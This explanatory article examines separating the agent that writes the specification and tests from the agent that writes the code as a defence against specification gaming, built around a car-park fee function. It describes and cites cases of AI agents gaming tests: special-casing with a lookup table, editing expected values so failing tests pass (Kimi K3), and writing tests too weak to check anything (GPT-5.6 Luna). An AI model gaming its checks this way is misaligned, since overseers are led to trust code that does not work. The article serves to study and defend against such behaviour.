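# Separating the agent that writes the specification from the agent that writes the code, as a defence against specification gaming

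## What does it mean to separate the specification writer from the coder?

People who program with AI can give one model the whole job, or they can have one model specify what the program must do and another write the code. Separating the two roles is a defence against specification gaming, the known problem that automated systems sometimes meet the stated goal but miss its purpose.

The operator of a car park wants a function that works out what each driver owes. The request is one line: first half hour free, then $3 an hour, no more than $20 a day. That line has a gap in it. A driver who stays 90 minutes owes $3 if paid time begins when the free half hour ends, but $6 if the clock counts from arrival once the free half hour is over. Someone has to choose and write the choice down. The result is a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do:

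> A stay of up to 30 minutes is free. A longer stay costs $3 for each hour or part of an hour, counted from arrival. No 24-hour period, counted from arrival, costs more than $20.

A specification can also take the form of formulas in logic, or of tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Four tests for the car park, with stays in minutes, might be:

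```python
assert fee(30) == 0
assert fee(31) == 3
assert fee(90) == 6
assert fee(600) == 20
```

A *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether a program's output is correct. Here the oracle is the column of numbers on the right, which someone had to work out from the prose. If that person had overlooked "counted from arrival", the third line would list 3 as the expected output, and a correct program would fail that test.

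The implementation is the code that does the work:

```python
import math

def fee(minutes):
    if minutes <= 30:
        return 0
    hours = math.ceil(minutes / 60)
    return min(3 * hours, 20)
```

This function passes all four tests but is wrong. Parking for two days should cost $40, but the function charges $20. None of the tests covers a stay longer than ten hours, so none catches the mistake. The tests only sample the behaviour that the prose describes, so the value of a pass depends on how well they cover that behaviour.

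Here is another function that passes:

```python
def fee(minutes):
    return {30: 0, 31: 3, 90: 6, 600: 20}[minutes]
```

It is a lookup table of the four test inputs, and it crashes on a stay of 45 minutes. Programmers call this *special-casing*, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem.

### Specification gaming, agents and contexts

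Special-casing is one kind of *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and one of its examples is a student who gets a good homework mark by copying from another student. When the check supplies the reward in a model's training, such behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*. The definition covers behaviour regardless of motive. Strictly, it includes the first parking function, which also passes the tests but undercharges drivers who stay longer than a day. The term is more useful if kept for code like the lookup table, which passes only because of how the check is built.

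An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a command line. It reads files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the output, and repeats until it stops. Its *context* is the text available to it during one session: the instructions, the files it has opened, its own earlier output, and error messages. A *fresh context* starts without the history of earlier work. Two agents can therefore be the same model in two contexts. An *orchestrator*, which is a program or another agent, must start them, pass files between them, and determine what happens next.

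An agent with a file editor can also pass a test by opening the test file and changing `== 6` to `== 3`, which a model that only generates text cannot do.

### Who wrote the tests, who can change them, who can read them

Three measures against gaming go by similar names, and descriptions of real systems often run them together.

*Separate authorship* means that the tests and the code come from different contexts, even if the same model wrote both. A *write lock* is a technical control that stops the coding agent from changing the tests or undoes its changes, for instance by restoring the original file before the test run that decides whether the code passes. A prompt instruction that forbids edits is not a write lock. The coding agent can read *visible tests* while it works but cannot read *hidden tests*. *Held-out tests* are hidden tests that a team keeps for a final check.

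The car park operator could adopt any one of these and skip the rest.

Suppose separate authorship is the only safeguard. One agent receives the prose and writes the four tests. A second agent, in a fresh context, receives the prose and the tests and writes `fee`. Both work in one folder with the same permissions. If the second agent's function returns 3 for a 90-minute stay, the third test fails, and the agent can repair the function or edit the test. This arrangement doesn't prevent the edit or the lookup table. The operator does gain a second reading of the prose. If the two agents interpret "counted from arrival" differently, a failing test reveals the difference, at least until someone edits the test.

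Suppose the write lock is the only safeguard. A single agent writes the tests and then the code in one session, and the orchestrator makes the test file read-only between the two steps. If the agent misreads the clause, its test requires 3 for 90 minutes, its function returns 3, and everything passes, so the lock protects a wrong test. The lock doesn't prevent a lookup table either, because the agent can copy answers out of the test file without editing it.

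With hidden tests alone, one agent writes both its own tests and its own code, and can edit either. The operator withholds a list of fifty real stays, with fees that a cashier worked out by hand, and runs the finished function on them. The lookup table fails on the first stay that is not among its four. The hidden tests need an outside author, since an agent cannot be ignorant of tests written in its own context, but the agent still writes the tests it works against from minute to minute. Hiding the tests also doesn't lock them. On a Unix system, permission to write in a folder is normally enough to delete or replace a file there, even one the user can't read. A coding agent that cannot open the cashier's list might still be able to replace it with an empty one.

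### Older practices

In accounting and computer security, separation (or segregation) of duties is the rule that no one person should control a whole process. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks managers to consider keeping authority, custody and accounting apart so that, roughly, the official who approves a payment does not also hold the money and keep the books. For information technology, the aim is that no individual controls all the critical stages of a process. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees may collude.

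In the security version, NIST, the US standards institute, lists "programming" and "quality assurance and testing" among the functions that an organisation should give to different individuals. The list is in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which NIST has since revised. NIST's larger catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, adds that organisations enforce the separation through account management and access controls, so an organisation chart is not enough. This practice comes close to separate authorship with a write lock, but it does not require that the programmer be unable to read the tests.

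The analogy is weak when both agents are copies of one model. NIST's stated purpose is to make malevolent activity harder without collusion, so the rule assumes that people would have to conspire to fail together. Two copies of one model may misread the same clause in the same way without conspiring.

Test-driven development (TDD) is often the first thing programmers think of when they hear that tests should come before code, but it separates nobody from anybody. One programmer writes both. Beck, in *Canon TDD*, an article of December 2023, gives the cycle in five steps:

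1. List the scenarios that the new behaviour should cover.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a runnable test.
3. Change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, adding to the list any new scenario that comes to mind.
4. Tidy the design, if it needs tidying.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

A programmer writing the car park's fee function might first list the cases to test: the free half hour, the first paid minute, the second hour, the daily limit and the two-day stay. They might then write `assert fee(30) == 0` for the first case, make it pass, and go on to the next.

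Two of the mistakes Beck lists now turn up in discussions of AI agents. One is deleting assertions so that a test appears to pass. The other is running the code, copying the value it computes and pasting that into the test as the expected value. Beck objects that the second mistake defeats the double checking that gives TDD much of its value. The programmer should arrive at the 6 twice, once by reading the price rule and once by running the function. Nothing in the TDD cycle prevents either mistake, so it relies on the programmer wanting the check to be real.

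A third item on the list is awkward for anyone who wants a separate tester. Beck considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests before writing any code, because making the first test pass may change a decision that all the others depend on, and the others then need rework. A tester who hands over a finished suite makes this mistake, and the only practice separation shares with TDD is writing the test first.

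The closest precedent for this separation is Cleanroom software engineering, which IBM developed in the 1980s. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) took the name from hardware manufacture, where preventing defects takes priority over removing them. Developers argued on paper, in group inspections, that each piece of the design met its specification, and the software then went to system test without any debugging by them. Six years later, Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* stated the rule bluntly as "no execution by the development team". A separate certification team was the first to run the code. It sent errors back to the developers and withdrew the software from testing if the quality was too low.

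The certification team wrote its tests from a document separate from the developers', a *usage specification* it drew up to describe how people would use the product and how often. Mills and colleagues treat usage as a probability distribution and draw the tests from it, so the tests reflect what users will do and the results give an estimate of the mean time to failure. For an airport car park, such a sample would soon include a two-day stay and expose the faulty daily limit. This might take months for a supermarket car park, but the fault would also cost the operator little there.

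Cleanroom was stricter than most current arrangements for AI agents in that developers could not run their own code, whereas a coding agent works largely by running things and reading the errors. It was looser about who wrote the specification. Linger has the development team create the functional specification, with a separate specification team only for large projects. In a small Cleanroom project, then, the coders wrote the specification, and the separation was between the code and its tests.

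### One session for everything

Single authorship was thus ordinary practice well before language models. What is new is that one agent can write the specification, the tests, the code and the report of success in a single context, with no colleague involved. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) argues that the old habits do not carry over to agents. A developer who agrees to write a failing test first will mostly do so, because the developer understands the reason for it. For an agent, Hartman argues, the rule is a piece of text that has effect only while it is in the context, stands out against competing instructions and takes no more effort to obey than to get around. Hartman describes GitHub's Spec Kit, one of several frameworks in which a written specification precedes the code, as having a single agent run the pipeline from specification to implementation. Hartman develops a competing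 framework, so the comparison calls for some care.

That framework, Consort, divides the work among agents with fixed roles. One draws up the list of tests. During the build, one handles the tests and another handles the code. They share no memory and communicate through files on disk, so the orchestrator can restart any of them in a fresh context without losing anything. By default, it does this when resuming an old session would leave less than 40 percent of the model's context window free. Consort combines separate authorship with a write lock on the approved tests, which the coding agent is given to read but cannot change while it works. Hartman describes his claim that this approach yields better software as a hypothesis for a later experiment.

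*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives both roles to one agent. In one continuous conversation, the agent writes tests, then writes code, then revises both for up to ten rounds. After a failed run, the prompt encourages it to look for the cause in either the code or the tests. After a successful run, the prompt suggests making the tests stronger. The agent never sees the project's own tests, which are used only for the final verdict. The design therefore has hidden tests, but the working tests have no separate author and the agent can change them.

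Yu and colleagues have a reason for this besides the difficulty of coordinating several agents. Model-generated tests are often wrong, and an agent that must treat them as fixed will change correct code to fit them. Suppose the car park's tester had written 3 where the specification requires 6. An agent that can edit tests could go back to the prose and correct the 3, which Consort's coder could not do, but it could also change a correct 6 to a 3.

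## Why does writing both the tests and the code invite gaming?

An agent that writes both the tests and the code can pass the tests in three ways that don't show the code is correct, and one of them doesn't involve cheating.

The agent can weaken a test after failing it, for instance by changing the expected result for a 90-minute stay from 6 to the 3 that its code returns. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a real case from a study in which agents wrote engineering calculations and checked their own work. The model Kimi K3 had the correct expected stress in its test, but replaced it with a calculation that matched its wrong output, and the test then passed.

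The agent can also write an easy test beforehand, such as `assert fee(90) > 0`, which almost any pricing rule would pass. In another run from the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test with a margin of error larger than the movement the test was supposed to check, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

The agent can also misread a requirement, such as "counted from arrival", and put the same misreading in both the tests and the code. Hamdi and colleagues found an error shared by the tests and the code in 28.5% of the 249 failed runs they examined.

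An agent will regularly weaken tests or write easy ones only if it is under some pressure to pass, such as an instruction to keep going until the tests pass, or training that rewarded passing. A single instance may be carelessness. GPT-5.6 Luna's wide margin could have been, and the test file would look the same either way. The misreading can happen without any pressure to pass. An agent that aimed only to charge drivers correctly would still charge $3, so making models more honest would not prevent it.

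A fourth route to gaming is special-casing, where the code looks up the expected output for each test input in a table. This depends on the coder seeing the tests, and it works equally well whoever wrote them.

| Route to a meaningless pass | Needs a pull towards passing? | Measure that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening a test after failing it | Yes | Write lock |
| Writing an easy test beforehand | Yes | Separate authorship |
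| Putting one misreading in both tests and code | No | Separate authorship, if the two authors err differently |
| Special-casing visible tests | Yes | Hidden tests |

Having a separate agent write the tests helps prevent easy tests, because the tester doesn't have to pass them. This helps less if training rewards both agents whenever the code passes, since the tester then benefits from being lenient. Hiding the tests from the coder stops it from copying the answers.

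Hidden tests from an outside author would also expose bad code that got through by any of the other routes, if they test the relevant behaviour. But the outside author may misread the specification in the same way as the coder.

### The chance that both authors misread the same requirement

Suppose one author writes the tests and another writes the code, and each misreads a given requirement with probability *m*. If their misreadings are unrelated, the chance that both misread it is *m* × *m*. If their misreadings tend to coincide, the chance is higher. The correlation *ρ* measures that tendency: it is 0 when the misreadings are unrelated and 1 when each author misreads exactly what the other misreads. A yes-or-no event with probability *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so the correlation adds *ρ* times that amount:

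P(both misread) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A single author is the case *ρ* = 1, because one reading serves for both the tests and the code. The formula then reduces to *m*. With *m* = 0.1:

| | Both misread | Only the tester misreads | Only the coder misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author (*ρ* = 1) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Two authors, *ρ* = 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Two independent authors (*ρ* = 0) | 1% | 9% | 9% |

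A specification with 20 requirements then produces an average of 2 undetected misreadings with one author, 1.1 with two authors whose misreadings are half-correlated, and 0.2 with two who misread independently.

These figures rest on four assumptions:

- Both authors misread equally often.
- There is only one way to misread each requirement, so two authors who both misread it agree with each other.
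- The tests cover the requirement.
- When only one author misreads, someone sees the failing test and settles the matter by going back to the prose.

The assumption that only one misreading is possible makes the figures too pessimistic, because two different misreadings of the price rule would conflict and cause a test to fail. The assumption about coverage makes them too optimistic. Nobody wrote a test for the two-day stay, so the coder's mistake alone was enough for the error to go undetected.

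A lot depends on the last assumption. If the coder never questions the tests and changes its code until they pass, the finished code follows the tester's reading, even when the tester misread the specification. That happens 10% of the time in every row of the table, which is no better than a single author. The second reading helps only if a disagreement sends someone back to the specification. The danger of fitting code to mistaken tests led Yu and colleagues to let their agent correct its own tests.

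### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers were arguing about the size of *ρ* long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Some advocates also saw this as an easy way to get a test oracle. They would run two versions on many inputs and count an output as correct when the versions agreed. A test with an expected value is similar, because the tester derives the answer from the specification separately. These methods all rely on the separate authors making different mistakes.

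Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

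Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake, since they had rewritten it after another group's experiment revealed ambiguities.

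One explanation they suggest is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. That alone can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose one requirement in five is tricky, each author has an even chance of misreading a tricky one, and nobody misreads the rest. Each author then misreads 10% of the requirements. But two authors who never communicate will both misread the same 5% (a fifth times a quarter), which is five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent and corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.44.

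Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed on average in 0.07% of cases, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published for its own. The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answer that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input,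 and they found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. The critics also complained that the six-page specification left little room for diverse solutions. Knight and Leveson respond that UCLA's 64-page specification left less room because it prescribed algorithms and data structures.

Much of this is two camps defending their own methods, but one piece of evidence in the reply is harder to dismiss. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the independence assumption. Butler and Finelli, also of NASA, call the assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The objection that students are not professionals remains open, and Knight and Leveson concede that it applies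 to all the university experiments.

The comparisons above are between programs, but Knight and Leveson's reply also covers testers and coders. They argue that if programmers are likely to make certain errors in common, the people who construct test data are likely to make them too. They cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the coincident failures.

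### Correlated errors between language models

Programs written by coding agents, like those written by the students, fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 admission tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs that followed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the programs written in Rust alone, two or more failed on 419 inputs, against about 5 expected.

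Most of the problems came from one geometric condition in the specification, which asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. Switching to different agent software, which mostly meant another company's models as well, helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent software and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different software.

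Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture.

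These percentages are relevant to the assumption that there is only one way to misread a requirement, but they are not values of *ρ*. If there are several ways, two agents that both misread the requirement might still expose each other's errors by misreading it differently. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this happens less often than it would by chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.77, the formula gives a joint error of about 8%, not far below the 10% for a single author. But forecasting probably overstates the problem, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if each reasoned separately. With a price rule, a careful reader can work out the right answer from the text.

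None of these studies measures *ρ* for a tester and a coder who read the same specification, but they make values near zero hard to believe. For that pair, the 1% in the table is therefore better treated as a limit than as a forecast.

### The same model again, or a different one

The easiest way to get a second author is to start the same model in a fresh context, so that the tester can't carry over the coder's reading. But the tester still has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a text. If those weights make the model likely to misread "counted from arrival", every new session is likely to misread it too.

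How much the fresh context helps therefore depends on what kind of errors the model makes. Let *p* be the chance that the model misreads a particular requirement when it starts afresh. This varies between requirements and averages *m*. Two fresh contexts both misread that requirement with probability *p*², and averaging over all the requirements gives

*ρ* = variance of *p* / *m*(1 − *m*)

If the errors are random slips, *p* is 0.1 for every requirement, so the variance is zero and the second session is as good as an independent author. If instead the model always misreads the same tenth of the requirements and never the others, *ρ* is 1 and the fresh context does not help. Real models presumably fall in between.

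A different model has its own probability, *q*, of misreading each requirement, and both models misread it with probability *p* × *q*. Changing models helps with requirements that are hard for one model and easy for the other, but makes little difference with those that are hard for both, as the enclosing circle was for many of the agents.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much voting among programs improves reliability, using twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They combined programs in groups of three, took a majority vote on each test, and calculated how much the vote would have improved on a single program if the programs had failed independently. Groups from one model achieved 27% of that improvement, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. With five programs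 per group, the figures were 24% and 44%. All twelve models did better in mixed groups of three than in groups of their own programs.

Changing the prompt made hardly any difference. Groups of three that shared a prompt achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and groups with different prompts achieved 44%. This suggests that telling the same model to think like a tester may not be enough to create a second author. The evidence isn't conclusive, because every prompt asked for a program, whether through step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. A tester works out individual answers and needs no general algorithm, so it may make different mistakes.

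Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, the inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. In the car park, these would be stays of exactly 30 minutes or 24 hours. Testers concentrate on such inputs because mistakes are common there. The operator therefore most needs an independent second author for these inputs, but one from the same model may be least independent on them.

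It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Nogueira and colleagues instead measured failures on the same test. They found the strongest correlations between pairs of weak models, while stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But they left out the largest models available at the time, so their result may not hold for the models that companies now use as coding agents.

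A different model is not automatically a better tester, either, because one weaker than the coder will misread more requirements. Suppose the tester misreads 20% of them, the coder misreads 10%, and their errors are independent. The share that both misread is then only 2%, compared with 5.5% for two sessions of the coder's own model with half-correlated errors. But the share that only the tester misreads rises from 4.5% to 18%, so correct code fails a wrong test four times as often. Each time, someone has to go back to the prose requirements and notice that the test is at fault.

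## How is the work divided between agents with fresh contexts?

Dividing the work means deciding which files each agent receives and which it may write. In the car park example, three agents and an orchestrator can turn the one-line request into a working function, with the operator approving the requirements.

| Step | Who acts | Reads | May write | Hands on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specifying agent, then the operator | The request and the operator's answers to questions | Requirements and interface | The approved file |
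| 2 | Testing agent | The approved file | Test files | The tests and the command that runs them |
| 3 | Orchestrator | The tests and an empty stub | A log | The tests, if all of them failed |
| 4 | Coding agent | The approved file and any earlier reports | Source code | A candidate function |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The candidate and the tests | A short report | The report to the coder, or the finished function to the operator |

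Steps 4 and 5 repeat until every test passes or the coder runs out of attempts.

### From the request to the finished function

The specifying agent first asks the operator about whatever the request leaves open, such as whether the clock starts on arrival and whether the second day has its own maximum. It then writes numbered requirements and an interface, which describes how other code calls the function:

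```
R1. A stay of up to 30 minutes is free.
R2. A longer stay costs $3 for each hour or part of an hour,
    counted from arrival.
R3. No 24-hour period, counted from arrival, costs more than $20.
R4. A negative stay is an error.

fee(minutes: int) -> int
    minutes: length of the stay in whole minutes
    returns: the amount owed in whole dollars
    raises:  ValueError if minutes is negative
```

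The tester and the coder never communicate, so both need the interface if their files are to fit together. Without it, the tester might call `fee(90)` while the coder wrote `parking_fee(arrival, departure)`, and every test would fail for a reason unrelated to the price. The numbering makes it possible to trace each test, and later each failure, to a particular requirement.

The operator should read these few lines carefully, because the other two agents learn about the job only from them. If R2 said "counted from the end of the free half hour", the tester and the coder would agree on the wrong price.

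Some teams put a lot of work into writing the specification. At 8th Light, a software consultancy, an agent interviews the developer until the requirements are specific enough to check, as Haldeman describes in *Teaching the Agent Our Craft* (2026). HireNimbus, which runs software for small service firms, has an agent draft each specification in two passes, the first to fill gaps and the second to remove requirements nobody asked for. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi explain in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) that they added the second pass because the first drafts asked for too much and the later agents treated every invented requirement as mandatory. If the car park's specifying agent made up a $50 charge for lost tickets, the tester would test for it and the coder would build it.

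The testing agent starts in a fresh context with the approved file and writes, for example:

```python
import pytest
from parking import fee

def test_r1_half_hour_is_free():
    assert fee(30) == 0

def test_r2_counts_from_arrival():
    assert fee(90) == 6

def test_r3_two_days():
    assert fee(2880) == 40

def test_r3_ten_minutes_into_second_day():
    assert fee(1450) == 23

def test_r4_negative_stay():
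    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        fee(-1)
```

The 23 comes from a stay of 24 hours and 10 minutes. The first day reaches the $20 maximum, and the 25th hour has begun, which adds $3.

Before any real code exists, the orchestrator runs the tests against a stub, a function with the right name and no content:

```python
def fee(minutes):
    raise NotImplementedError
```

All five tests should fail on this stub. If one passes, it doesn't depend on what the function does, so the orchestrator sends it back to the tester. For example, the last test would pass if it accepted any error instead of only a `ValueError`. The choice of stub also matters, because a stub that returned 0 would pass the first test even though nothing is wrong with that test.

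*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) uses the same method in larger projects. The functions under test contain only placeholders that stop with an "implementation hidden" error, so the testing agents can run their tests without learning how the real program behaves. The evaluator also discards any changes the agents make outside the test files.

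When the job is to repair an existing program, the unrepaired program replaces the stub. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the testing agent up to five attempts to write a test that fails cleanly on the faulty program. If it doesn't succeed, the coder's first repair goes forward without test feedback.

A failure on the stub shows only that the test can fail. The weak test `assert fee(90) > 0` and the wrong test `assert fee(90) == 3` both fail on the stub.

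The coding agent now receives the approved file, but in this version of the workflow it doesn't receive the tests. Suppose it writes the function that charges $20 for any long stay. The orchestrator copies the function into a clean folder, runs the tests there and reports that two passed and three failed, two of them under R3 and one under R4. The coder rereads those two requirements and corrects the function:

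```python
import math

def fee(minutes):
    if minutes < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative stay")
    if minutes <= 30:
        return 0
    days, rest = divmod(minutes, 24 * 60)
    return 20 * days + min(3 * math.ceil(rest / 60), 20)
```

All five tests pass, and the orchestrator delivers the function to the operator.

### Whether the tester sees the code

In this workflow the tester can't see the code because nobody has written it yet. Many people work in the opposite order, asking a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five models solve short programming tasks, kept incorrect solutions, and asked the same models for tests. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the incorrect solution and passed on a correct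 one.

Tests the models wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, while tests they wrote in a fresh context from the task description alone detected 25%.

Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the code out of view. When the models started afresh with both the description and the faulty code, they detected about 13 percentage points fewer faults than with the description alone. With only the code, they detected about 2 points fewer again, so adding the description to the code helped little. Starting a new session for the tester therefore gains very little if the orchestrator then gives it the source file. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing the tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

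The two kinds of tests ran similar proportions of the code. Konstantinou and colleagues think the difference probably lies in the expected values. A tester who has read a function that returns 20 for a two-day stay may test that stay and write down 20 as the right answer.

The detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. The models were also mostly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study covered only faulty code, so it cannot show whether a tester benefits from reading correct code.

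Sometimes a tester has to look at the program because nobody fixed an interface in advance. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *3D GameDev Arena*, where agents build browser games from an empty folder. One agent writes the acceptance criteria before any game exists. After the build, other agents inspect the game's code to find out how to operate it, but they must take every expected value from the specification. If the specification sets the wind-up at 30% of an attack, the test might read a duration field in one game and compare two timestamps in another, but the expected value is 30% in both. This is a benchmark procedure, but a development team could also use it. Hamdi and colleagues let their tester run a compiled version of the code without giving it the source.

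### What the coder learns from a failure

The orchestrator could report the failure on the two-day stay in any of these ways:

- Three of five tests failed.
- Two tests failed under R3 and one under R4.
- `fee(2880)` returned 20, but the test expected 40.
- The full output, together with the test file.

The first report reveals almost nothing, but the coder may not find the fault. The third reveals an expected answer, which a coder that wanted to special-case could copy into a lookup table. With five tests, it would soon have all the answers, so hiding the test file achieves little if the orchestrator prints the expected values every time a test fails. Naming the failed requirement is a reasonable compromise because the coder then has to work out the answer from the prose, but this works only if the prose is clear.

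Published designs differ a lot in how much the coding agent learns about the tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the coding agent has the tests and runs them itself after each change. Tao and colleagues hide the test's source but return up to 6,000 characters of output, which can easily include an expected value. Hamdi and colleagues pass on the names of the failed tests and the tester's written comments.

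*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) splits the tests instead. One agent writes two sets of tests from a product specification, one visible to a second agent and one hidden from it. The second agent revises its work, a prompt for another agent, until it passes the visible tests. The hidden tests serve only to measure the outcome, and their results never go back to the second agent. The same split would work for the parking function. The drawback is that nobody can use the hidden tests to fix anything, because that would start to leak them.

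None of these four works compares different amounts of feedback on the same tasks, so the choice is still a matter of judgement.

### One model or several

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to have a different model write the tests. Tao and colleagues' results suggest first checking how good that model's tests are. They had Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. It fixed 61.2% of the bugs without tests from another agent, 57.3% with tests from a second instance of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol.

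Test quality probably explains most of this. For 22% of the bug reports, the small model produced a test that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct repair, compared with 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A coder that keeps revising its work to satisfy bad tests can turn a correct repair into a wrong one.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved when it filled both roles, from 81.5% to 85.7%, so using one model is not necessarily a mistake. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks, the gain was only 0.7 points. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks require several behaviours at once, while their tester concentrates on one. The coder also got extra rounds of revision in the runs with tests, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the tests from that of more attempts.

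A team with access to two strong models can simply try both arrangements, as Hamdi and colleagues did.

### Who decides when the coder disputes a test

Suppose the tester assumed that every new day begins with a free half hour and wrote 20 as the expected fee for 24 hours and 10 minutes. The coder's correct function returns 23, so it fails the test.

Tao and colleagues let the coder submit code that fails a test if it thinks the test is wrong. This protects correct code from bad tests, but it also lets a mistaken coder dismiss a good test. Their experiments use a separate set of official tests for the final judgement, but the car park operator has no such set. Hamdi and colleagues let the tester make the final decision, so a bad test can block correct code.

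A third party can decide instead. At HireNimbus, an arbiter sorts each failure into one of four classes:

| Finding | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The code breaks a clear requirement | The coder fixes the code |
| The specification leaves out something necessary | Someone adds the requirement, and the work starts again |
| The specification allows several readings | Someone clarifies it, and the coder starts again |
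| The failure comes from the test environment or is irrelevant | Someone adjusts the tests or the environment |

People take over when the arbiter cannot reliably classify a failure, and they approve changes to the specification when the stakes are high. Having a separate failure class for ambiguous specifications prevents a lot of wasted work, because a coder can retry many times without learning which of two reasonable readings the tester used.

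A language model acting as arbiter could also misread the specification, so it helps to require evidence for its verdicts. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for test suites that agents write from specifications, does this. To blame the test, the judge must quote the sentence that the test misread or that states the correct behaviour. If no sentence covers the behaviour, the specification is at fault.

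In the parking dispute, the arbiter could quote R1, which makes a *stay* of up to 30 minutes free. This stay lasted more than 24 hours, so the test is wrong and the tester should correct it. If the dispute were about lost tickets, the arbiter would find nothing to quote, and the question would go to the operator.

The arbiter can act only when a test fails. Sengupta and colleagues report that HireNimbus built 17 features over three to four weeks, and that the system caught five bugs or gaps before the code went into the main version. But a payment feature passed its tests in two rounds and still calculated some bills wrongly. It ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the payment system, and it did not apply discounts correctly. The specification covered neither case, so the tester had no reason to test them. These results come from the company's own early use, with no single-agent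 version for comparison, so they show how the process can fail but not whether it is better than using a single agent.

### How far the coder still shapes its own tests

Several published workflows have a separate testing agent, but the coder's influence on the tests varies. It is weakest in codecentric's *Don't Let Your AI Cheat* (March 2026), which uses two sessions of the coding tool Claude Code on a small website with a login page. The coding agent reads the specification and writes the source code. The testing agent starts in a different folder, reads a list of scenarios and operates the site through a browser. In one scenario, a visitor who enters the correct passcode should arrive at the home page. The two agents share only the running website.

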